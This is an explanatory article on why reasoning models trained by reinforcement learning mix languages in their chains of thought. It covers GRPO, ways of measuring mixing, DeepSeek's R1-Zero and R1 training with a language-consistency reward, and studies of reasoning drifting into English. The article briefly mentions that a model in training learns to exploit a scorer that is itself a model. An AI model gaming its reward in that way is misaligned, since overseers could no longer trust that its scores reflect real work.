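# Language mixing in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and rewards for language consistency

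## What is language mixing, and how are reasoning models trained?

Language mixing is the use of more than one human language within a single chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Interest in it grew after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by rewarding correct answers. The model sometimes combined English and Chinese while working through a problem. For a successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported that performance fell slightly. The case matters beyond multilingual software because the original reward ignored language, so the mixing appeared without being directly rewarded or penalised.

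### From language model to reasoning model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A multilingual model has one vocabulary for all its languages, so a Chinese word is always a possible continuation in the middle of an English sentence, though usually an improbable one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits these probabilities to a very large collection of documents.

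Later stages train this text-continuing model to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce them word for word. The model learns the patterns in the examples, including their language. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that such examples are mostly monolingual because people have to be able to read them.

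In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating examples. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers also call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that has to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its additions and puts its answer in a box. A short script then extracts the answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if the two match. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against test cases instead. The script would return the same reward if the model had written its additions in Chinese, or alternated between English and Chinese. DeepSeek's rules for R1-Zero included a second reward for enclosing the reasoning between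 set markers, which did not depend on language either.

Models that have had a lot of this training, or that have learned to imitate the output of one that has, are called reasoning models. Their chains of thought can be thousands of tokens long.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, one round of it goes as follows.

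1. The current model writes a group of G outputs, each with its own chain of thought and answer. DeepSeek sampled 16.
2. A rule gives each output *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm computes each output's advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. The update makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those of outputs with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a probability.

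Suppose the group has four outputs and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct output gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training objective, notes that group-relative estimates depend on the convention for the standard deviation. In this example, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. If all four outputs are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

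Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a larger advantage. One success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of 3.87, against 1.73 for one among four. Lambert describes a disagreement over whether this is a flaw. Some researchers drop the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But dropping it weakens the signal from hard problems that only a few attempts solve, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

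When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an output gets the same advantage. If a chain of thought reaches the right answer in a mixture of English and Chinese, the update raises the probability of the whole text, including the language mixing.

The standard GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to text. Developers keep a fixed copy of an earlier version of the model, called the reference model, and subtract from the objective an amount that grows as the new model departs from it. The penalty is largest where the new model favours text that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model seldom switched languages, a strong penalty would therefore hold back language switching, along with most other changes. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight,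 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall. Lambert reports that many reasoning models have since been trained without the penalty.

### Mixing, and what it is easily confused with

Here is an invented chain of thought. The question, in English, asks what remainder 2¹⁰ leaves on division by 7.

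> First find a pattern in the powers of 2. 因为 2³ = 8，余数是 1, so the remainders repeat every three steps. 所以 2¹⁰ has the same remainder as 2¹, which is 2.

The Chinese phrases mean "because", "the remainder is" and "therefore". The reasoning is sound, and someone who reads both languages can follow it easily. Real cases look much like this. For example, Li and colleagues quote a Chinese sentence about division by zero that ends in the English word "undefined".

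A model may also reason wholly in a language other than the question's. If it receives a French question, thinks entirely in English and replies in French, its chain of thought isn't mixed, but a French speaker who doesn't know English still cannot check the reasoning. In practice, there is no sharp line between this and mixing. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, gathered reasoning from 17 models on prompts in 23 languages and found that when models mixed languages, they often used the question's language less than another. English dominated for most prompt languages, and Chinese tended to dominate for Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

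Answering in the wrong language affects the text after the reasoning, which is the part most users read. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that answers mostly stayed in the question's language even when the reasoning did not. Researchers use these terms loosely. DeepSeek-AI's use of "language mixing" includes the possibility that DeepSeek-R1 will both reason and reply in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition that covers any reasoning step with tokens from a language other than the prompt's, including steps in a chain of thought written entirely in one foreign language.

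Finally, a chain of thought can stay in English and still become odd or illegible, filling up with clipped phrases or words used in unusual senses. Language drift is the broader term for any movement away from ordinary human usage, including switching languages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained from the same starting point on the same unfamiliar task, with only the random seed changed, became less legible to one another. A reward that counts English words would not reduce drift that stays within English.

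It is debatable whether language mixing is a fault, since bilingual people do it too, a habit linguists call code-switching. According to research reviewed by Li and colleagues, speakers switch to express an idea more precisely, to fill a gap where one language lacks a word, or to save effort on the task. Lin and Jurgens see parallels in models, which often quote part of a question in its original language or translate it into a language with more training data, much as people fall back on the language they know better. The resemblance suggests, but does not establish, that switching serves the same purpose in models. Lambert instead lists switching languages, along with repeated text and excess special characters, as a symptom of optimisation that has gone wrong. Both interpretations can fit the same transcript, so deciding between them requires experiments that compare accuracy with and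 without switching.

### How researchers measure mixing

The simplest measure is the share of words in the target language, the one the reasoning is supposed to be in, which is usually the language of the question. DeepSeek-AI used this share as its language-consistency reward. Excluding numbers and formulas, the invented example has 22 English words and 4 Chinese ones, so its share is 85%. The count depends on how the Chinese text is divided into words, because Chinese is written without spaces between them.

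Li and colleagues instead detect language switches by script. Their program records a switch wherever a run of Chinese characters is followed by a run of Latin letters, or the reverse. The invented example has four switches. They also report how many problems contain any switch and what fraction of tokens is outside the prompt's language. These two figures can differ widely for the same model. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, switched at least once on 77.4% of a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, but only 4.28% of its tokens were in another language.

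Script distinguishes English from Chinese but not English from French, and Chinese characters also occur in Japanese. Studies that cover many languages therefore use automatic language identification. Wang and colleagues run fastText on each line of the reasoning and compute the entropy of the languages' shares of the lines, which is zero when every line is in the same language and highest when the languages are evenly balanced. Lin and Jurgens label individual words and compute measures including the Code-mixing Index, the fraction of words, excluding language-independent tokens, that are outside the dominant language. For the invented example, the index is 4/26, or 0.15.

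*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) assigns a whole chain of thought to a language if at least 80% of its letters are in that language, and otherwise counts it as mixed. In 93% of cases, a second detector agreed with this rule about whether a chain was mixed. The invented example switches language four times, but 93% of its letters are English, so the rule would class it as English.

The measures also differ in which phenomena they register. Applied word by word to the reasoning that follows an English question, they would give these results:

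| What the model does | Share of English words | Switches | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates English and Chinese | between 0 and 1 | one or more | above 0 |
| Reasons wholly in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons in English, answers in Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons in strange but purely English wording | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A study that relied on entropy or switch counts alone would record a model that always reasoned in the wrong language as perfectly consistent.

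Each of these counts also requires a decision about which text belongs to no language. Readers of English and Chinese share mathematical notation, and program code uses English keywords whoever writes it. The invented example contains six numbers and formulas. Counting them as English raises its English share to 88%, while keeping them in the total as belonging to neither language lowers it to 69%. Li and colleagues remove formulas, digits and Greek letters, then function names such as "sin", single letters, and capitalised strings of two or three letters, which usually label points in a diagram. That last rule would also remove "LCM", an English abbreviation for least common multiple. They treat "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence as a switch to English terminology, although it is a French surname that a Chinese writer might have left in Latin letters.

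Automatic language identification also makes errors. Wang and colleagues mark a line as unknown when fastText's confidence falls below 0.5. They note that such lines usually mix languages or consist mostly of symbols, so some of the mixing the method is meant to find is counted as unknown instead. The word-level labels that Lin and Jurgens use were right 93.3% of the time on a held-out sample. At that rate, a 1,000-word chain of thought would have about 67 wrong labels, more than the roughly 43 foreign tokens implied by the figure for QwQ-32B-Preview. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tools and languages, but it suggests that light mixing can fall within the tool's margin of error, and that a gap of a few percentage points between two papers means little unless both counted in the same way.

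## What did DeepSeek report, and how did it train R1 differently?

DeepSeek described R1-Zero and R1 in a preprint in January 2025. A revised, peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers by using fewer humanlike descriptions of the models and explaining more about the training data. Most of what outsiders know about how DeepSeek dealt with language mixing comes from the *Nature* version's long supplement. Some results differ between the versions. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, is 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in the *Nature* version. The figures below follow the *Nature* version.

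### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. It argued that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs on hard problems, so imitating them could keep the model from finding better strategies. Skipping the step also meant that R1-Zero never trained on a set of tidy solutions in one language.

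Instead of examples, DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between set markers. DeepSeek deliberately limited the template to this structure and did not specify how to reason or in which language.

The accuracy and format rewards had equal weight. Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It abandoned them because steps are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check, and a model in training learns to exploit a scorer that is itself a model. As a result, R1-Zero could write anything between the markers without losing reward, as long as its answer was correct.

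All the training questions were in Chinese or English. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It excluded mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically.

Training lasted 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the method needed a strong base model. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their outputs grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME results did not improve meaningfully. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, explains that the base model must already find the right answer some of the time, because otherwise there is no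 successful attempt to reinforce.

R1-Zero did much worse on tasks other than problems with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its output, it scored 46.6, while DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, scored 86.1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares responses to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0. Language mixing was therefore one of several problems that made R1-Zero unready for ordinary users.

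### What DeepSeek disclosed about the mixing

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese as occasional and lists it as a shortcoming alongside poor readability. It doesn't report what share of outputs contained both languages, how many words were in the second language, or whether the problem was worse for Chinese questions than for English ones. So DeepSeek has published no figure for R1-Zero, the model that drew attention to language mixing, to compare with Li and colleagues' measurements of QwQ-32B-Preview.

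DeepSeek tracked other features of R1-Zero's writing during training. Three people compiled a list of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The combined frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. All ten words are English, so the count would miss any reflection in Chinese. Similar counts of Chinese and English words would have shown when the mixing began and whether it was still increasing when training stopped.

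DeepSeek has released R1-Zero for anyone to download, so other researchers can measure how much the finished model mixes languages, but they cannot reconstruct the course of training from it.

The preprint is more emphatic about R1, reporting that the model often mixed languages during its first round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the training questions came in more than one language. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the model on cleaned-up examples, but that alone had not solved the problem. DeepSeek suggests that the cause might be the pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English. A later section examines this explanation.

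### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, and used R1-Zero as a source of worked solutions. The training had four stages, and DeepSeek called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a small set of readable chains of thought, the cold-start data. This produced Dev1.
2. It trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for language consistency. This produced Dev2.
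3. It had Dev2 write solutions to a large number of problems, kept the good ones, added other material and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the resulting 800,000 or so examples. This produced Dev3.
4. It trained Dev3 by reinforcement learning on both checkable problems and general requests. This produced R1.

DeepSeek acted against language mixing in all four stages. Its most elaborate work was on the cold-start data. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each. It kept solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules that detected repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then revised the remaining solutions under instructions that included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution for the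 reader in the question's language.

Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then had a language model rewrite more solutions in the same style, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.

It is unclear why DeepSeek needed both a filter and a translation step, since a filter that caught every mixed solution would leave none to translate. The filter may have removed only the worst cases, or it may have let through reasoning that was wholly in the wrong language. DeepSeek gives neither the filter's threshold nor the number of solutions it removed, so outsiders can't tell from this step how common mixing was in R1-Zero's output.

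Reinforcement learning had favoured R1-Zero's original wording because it tended to end in correct answers. Rewriting meant that the next model learned instead from text revised mainly to be easier to read. DeepSeek acknowledged that this might lose something, writing that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", meaning people's existing ideas of what good reasoning looks like.

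DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold-start data as primarily product-driven, because it believes mixed languages disrupt comprehension and make users less satisfied. The same motive shaped the style of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says it reflects the company's design choices, not humanlike intelligence.

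In the second stage, DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward to the accuracy reward. This lowered performance slightly, which the preprint justifies by saying that people prefer the more readable output.

In the third stage, DeepSeek had Dev2 write several solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and discarded chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek combined with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, answering factual questions and translation. Mathematics and programming made up about three quarters of the final set.

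DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model on this set instead of continuing to train Dev2, so the first round of reinforcement learning affected R1 only through the text Dev2 had written. What Dev2 had learned from the language reward could carry over only as far as it showed in those examples, and the filter had already removed the ones that mixed languages. DeepSeek still thought a second language reward was necessary. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek reports using a language reward in the last stage too, a detail missing from the preprint.

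In that last stage, DeepSeek used separate reward models to score how helpful and how harmless R1's responses to general requests were. The helpfulness model was given only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A response could therefore get the highest helpfulness score even if its chain of thought mixed languages, which was another reason this stage needed a language consistency reward.

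Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together. DeepSeek puts the cost of renting the GPUs for those 5,000 hours at $10,000, which doesn't include the annotators' work.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a language reward, but it also filtered, translated and rewrote the examples that R1 learned from, and any of these steps could have reduced the mixing. Short accounts of R1 tend to credit the reward for the model's more consistent language. Science News, for example, describes the change from R1-Zero to R1 as an additional stage of reinforcement learning with a language reward.

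### Results at each stage

DeepSeek tested every intermediate model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on AIME 2024 and on the medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
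| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

On AIME, Dev1 scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero, and the later stages made up the loss. But Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on both medium and hard programming problems, which doesn't fit the explanation that cleaning up the language damaged the model's reasoning and more training repaired it.

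R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to little more than half a problem, although DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts at each one. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two other tests: 71.5 against 75.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 78.8 against 88.1 on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO).

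The comparison does not show that making the language consistent caused these two declines, because R1-Zero and R1 also differ in their fine-tuning data, their reasoning style, the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, and their training on general requests and safety. Any of these might lower a score on science or mathematics questions. On a Chinese test of factual knowledge, for example, R1 scored 63.7, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0. In the preprint, DeepSeek attributes the lower score to safety training, which made R1 refuse some of the questions, and says R1 could have scored over 70 without it.

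Comparing neighbouring stages does not isolate the effect of the language reward. Dev1 and R1-Zero are separate branches from the same base model, the first trained by imitation and the second by trial and error. Between Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek introduced both the language reward and reinforcement learning for accuracy, so the 15-point gain on AIME is their combined effect. The table would look the same if accuracy training had added 18 points and the language reward had taken away three. Dev3 then started again from the base model with far more data, some of it unrelated to reasoning. In the final stage, DeepSeek used the language reward together with rewards for accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness.

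To isolate the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek would have had to run the second stage from Dev1 both with and without it, keeping everything else the same. It did make this kind of comparison, but on a model with 7 billion parameters. A later section discusses those results.

### What R1 still got wrong

DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than Chinese or English. This is unsurprising given the training data. Every question in the reinforcement-learning stages was in Chinese or English, so the language reward never favoured reasoning in Portuguese or Korean, for example, over reasoning in English. The fine-tuning questions were also mainly in Chinese or English.

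For the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek tested the safety of R1's responses in 50 languages. Without the external safety filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service, R1 averaged 74.2% of the available points, close to the 75.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A response could earn full points whatever language R1 had reasoned in.

DeepSeek had not eliminated mixing between Chinese and English by the time the *Nature* paper appeared. Five days later, on 22 September 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced an update to a later model, V3.1, and listed "fewer CN/EN mix-ups" among the improvements users had asked for. It gave no rates and did not say whether the mix-ups were in the reasoning or the answers.

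DeepSeek has kept the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists a language-consistency reward for reasoning problems and for agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools. It also describes a way to keep the language consistent without a reward. While the model writes its attempts, DeepSeek prevents it from choosing very improbable tokens, a common technique called top-p sampling. DeepSeek then applies the same restriction when it updates the model on those attempts, so the permitted tokens are the same in both steps. It reports that this combination keeps the language consistent during reinforcement learning, but gives no measurements of the effect.

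## Why does the reasoning change language when only the answer is rewarded?

Suppose that a model in outcome-based reinforcement learning writes four outputs for an English question and gets three of them right. GRPO would score them like this:

| Output | Language of the reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English and Chinese | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | English and Chinese | 1 | +0.58 |
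| 3 | English | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | English | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The mixed outputs have an average advantage of +0.58. The English ones average −0.58, because output 4's negative advantage is larger in magnitude than output 3's positive advantage. The update therefore favours mixing, although the reward does not depend on language.

One group like this proves little. If language has no bearing on success, the wrong answer is as likely to come from a mixed output as from an English one, and when it comes from a mixed output, the update discourages mixing. Training steadily favors mixing only if mixed outputs do better on average over many groups.

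### How an unrewarded trait spreads

The same question arises for any trait that becomes more common in training without being rewarded. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, which researchers have so far discussed mostly through qualitative arguments.

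For a trait that an output either has or lacks, GRPO's advantage formula is enough to work out the basic pressure. For a given question, let *p* be the share of outputs that mix languages, *a* the success rate of those outputs, *b* the success rate of the others, and *s* the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of a mixed output is then

(1 − p)(a − b) / s

and multiplying by *p* gives the covariance between mixing and advantage:

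p(1 − p)(a − b) / s

If a single parameter set the log-odds of mixing, this second expression would measure how strongly training pushes that parameter. In the example, *p* is 0.5, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the two expressions equal 0.58 and 0.29.

The push disappears when mixed and unmixed outputs succeed equally often. It is also very weak when mixing is rare, even if mixing helps, because there are few mixed outputs to reinforce. With the same difference in success and the same *s*, the push is about 90 times as strong when 10% of outputs mix languages as when 0.1% do. A helpful trait can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

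GRPO subtracts the average reward for each question, so only differences between answers to the same question affect training. If a model mixes languages mainly on easy questions, its mixed outputs will be right more often overall, but this gives them no advantage. A simple correlation between mixing and accuracy across a whole test set therefore doesn't show that training favoured mixing.

### Why mixed outputs might score higher

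Switching languages may help the model reach the answer, for instance because it learned a method mostly from Chinese text. To test this, researchers can prevent a trained model from switching while leaving everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls, switching was probably helping. The next section covers experiments of this kind.

Mixing may instead accompany something else that helps, plausibly length, since R1-Zero's outputs grew longer as its accuracy rose. Suppose that every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a switch. A 200-token chain of thought would then have a 2% chance of containing a switch, and a 10,000-token one would have a 63% chance. If training favoured long outputs because they included checks of earlier steps, more outputs would contain a switch even if the chance per token never changed.

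Researchers can check for this by counting switches per thousand tokens and by comparing outputs of similar length for the same question. They can also translate a mixed chain of thought into one language and have the model continue from the translation. If the model reaches the right answer just as often, its accuracy depended on the content of the reasoning rather than the mix of languages.

The remaining possibility is chance. Even if mixing has no effect on reward, mixed outputs will score slightly better in some batches and slightly worse in others. The effects of these random differences mostly cancel out over training, while those of a consistent advantage accumulate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, so chance alone is a poor explanation for a large change, though it could explain a small one. Repeating the training with different random seeds would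 help test this, because mixing should increase in most runs if it is beneficial, but increase in some and decrease in others if the cause is chance.

The explanations can also work together. A lucky run of successes might make mixing common enough for a small real benefit to take over.

### Why little holds the language in place

These pushes would matter less if another part of the training kept the language fixed. Before reinforcement learning, a model usually continues a text in the same language, but each update can weaken that tendency.

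In R1-Zero's training, the KL penalty was the term that discouraged such changes, and it was weak. *DeepSeek-R1* computes it for each output from ρ, the probability that the reference model gives the output divided by the probability that the current model gives it:

penalty = ρ − ln ρ − 1

If the current model is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to write a particular mixed output, ρ is 0.001 and the penalty is about 5.9. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by 0.001, so it subtracts about 0.006 from the objective. A correct output in the example above contributes 0.58, roughly a hundred times as much.

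The penalty also fell back to zero every 400 steps, when DeepSeek replaced the reference model. Any mixing the model had picked up by then became part of the new standard, so modest changes could add up over the 26 such periods in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. As an invented example, if the odds of mixing rose by half in each period, they would end up almost 38,000 times as high as at the start. A pattern that began in one output in 100,000 would then appear in more than a quarter of outputs.

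Other training settings also left room for change. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set the clipping limit so high that it did not restrict the reinforcement of an output with a positive advantage until that output's probability had risen elevenfold. DeepSeek found that lower limits cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance. During that round, as in R1-Zero's training, it sampled outputs at a temperature of 1, so the model chose each token with the probability it had assigned to it. Unlikely words, including those in another language, therefore appeared occasionally and could be reinforced. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 for R1's final stage because higher values made the text incoherent.

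*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) states that GRPO is known to amplify drift toward a model's dominant language, but its own GRPO training uses no KL penalty.

### DeepSeek's explanation

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to pretraining on English and Chinese, which explains why the model mixed those two languages rather than using, for example, Korean.

But pretraining ended before reinforcement learning began, so it cannot by itself explain an increase in mixing during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trace most of the mixing to that later stage. DeepSeek's observation that training questions in several languages made mixing more common is more relevant here.

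One possible reason is that the model uses many of the same parameters for English and Chinese. An update that reinforces Chinese reasoning about a Chinese question may also make Chinese words more likely when the question is in English. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on English questions only and the other on questions in both languages, and compare how often each mixes languages when answering in English.

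### When reasoning collapses into English

Park and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, tracked the language of models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. As accuracy rises, the reasoning drifts from the question's language into the language that dominated pretraining, an effect they called "cross-lingual collapse" in an early version of the paper (June 2025).

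Park and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) had previously been trained mainly on English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) were more multilingual. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate the problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, retranslated any that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure, and checked that the translations kept every number. To measure the language of the reasoning, they removed the mathematical notation and sorted the remaining words by script.

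The effect is clearest when Llama is trained on Ukrainian questions. Between about steps 100 and 250, the Ukrainian share of the model's words fell steeply and English replaced it, while accuracy rose sharply. By the end of training, 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian and 96.8% were English, and its accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%.

The table shows the share of words in the question's language after each training run. The brackets show the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

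| Questions | OLMo 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

The reasoning collapsed into English in seven of the fifteen runs. In the other eight, the share of English words never fell by more than a percentage point. Such a one-sided pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

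Accuracy rose by an average of 33 points in the runs that collapsed and 8 points in those that did not. But five of the seven collapses were in OLMo 2, which started with very low scores and so had more room to improve. Llama's results are a better guide. It gained almost as much on Thai questions, where 84% of its words were still Thai, as on Ukrainian questions, where it had switched to English. So a large gain doesn't always require a change of language.

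In the early version, which covered only Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, Park and colleagues concluded that the drift is worse in languages with less training text. The fuller results fit this pattern less well. Qwen kept to Ukrainian but collapsed in Thai, Llama kept to Thai but collapsed in Ukrainian, and OLMo 2 collapsed even in Chinese.

The formula for the push suggests a better explanation: collapse requires both a large difference in success between the languages and some English to reinforce. Qwen's starting points, calculated from the reported changes, fit this well. Before training, it solved about 74% of the English versions of the same problems.

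| Questions | Accuracy before training | English words before training | Words in the question's language after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.1% | 7.9% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 35.6% | 1.5% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 38.7% | 1.2% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 36.6% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 34.8% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Qwen's reasoning collapsed only in Thai, where the gap in accuracy was large and the model used a fair amount of English. It had relatively little to gain from English in Chinese, though it already used some. It had much more to gain in Japanese, Korean and Ukrainian but rarely used English in those languages.

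Llama also collapsed only in the language where it had used the most English before training. That language was Ukrainian, where 16% of its words were English. This case is less certain because an appendix to the paper implies a much lower starting figure. Ten runs on two models are only suggestive, and we can't tell from the share of English words how many outputs were entirely in English.

### How English reasoning gets reinforced

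Park and colleagues attribute the drift toward English to the outputs that a model samples during training. In one example, Qwen solved a Korean word problem about two brothers' ages once in Korean and once in English. Both outputs reached the correct answer and earned the full reward. Over many problems, however, English reasoning succeeds more often, so the training updates reinforce it more and it becomes more common in the next round of sampling.

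The accuracy reward also does not penalize errors that leave the answer correct. A Japanese test question asked about roses and dahlias in a vase. A model whose reasoning had collapsed into English wrote about roses and daisies, but still got the correct total of 15 flowers.

Harder training problems made the drift away from Korean much stronger. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen on Korean GSM8K alone, 94.0% of its words on that test were still Korean after 2,000 steps. When they repeated the training with about 7,000 harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo added, the Korean share fell to 14.5% on GSM8K and from 86.5% to 2.1% on MATH500, a harder test. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The researchers argue that difficult problems widen the gap between what the model can do in English and in Korean.

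On GSM8K, the added problems raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 47.5%, yet the reasoning switched to English almost as completely. The switch seems to have spread from problems where English helped a lot to problems where it helped little. It even reached Korean general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training. There, the Korean share fell from 71.6% to 23.4%, while accuracy rose only from 31.5% to 33.4%.

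By contrast, after supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same two sets of problems, Qwen wrote 94.5% of its words on MATH500 in Korean, but its accuracy reached only 30.9%. This comparison with reinforcement learning does not isolate the effect of language, because the fine-tuned model imitated solutions while the other learned from its own attempts.

Larger models behaved in much the same way. An OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters ended with less than 1% of its words in Chinese or Korean, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, kept more than 90% in both. Park and colleagues also continued training one of the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, using Korean questions. Its share of Korean also fell steeply rather than recovering.

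### Does English cause the gain in accuracy?

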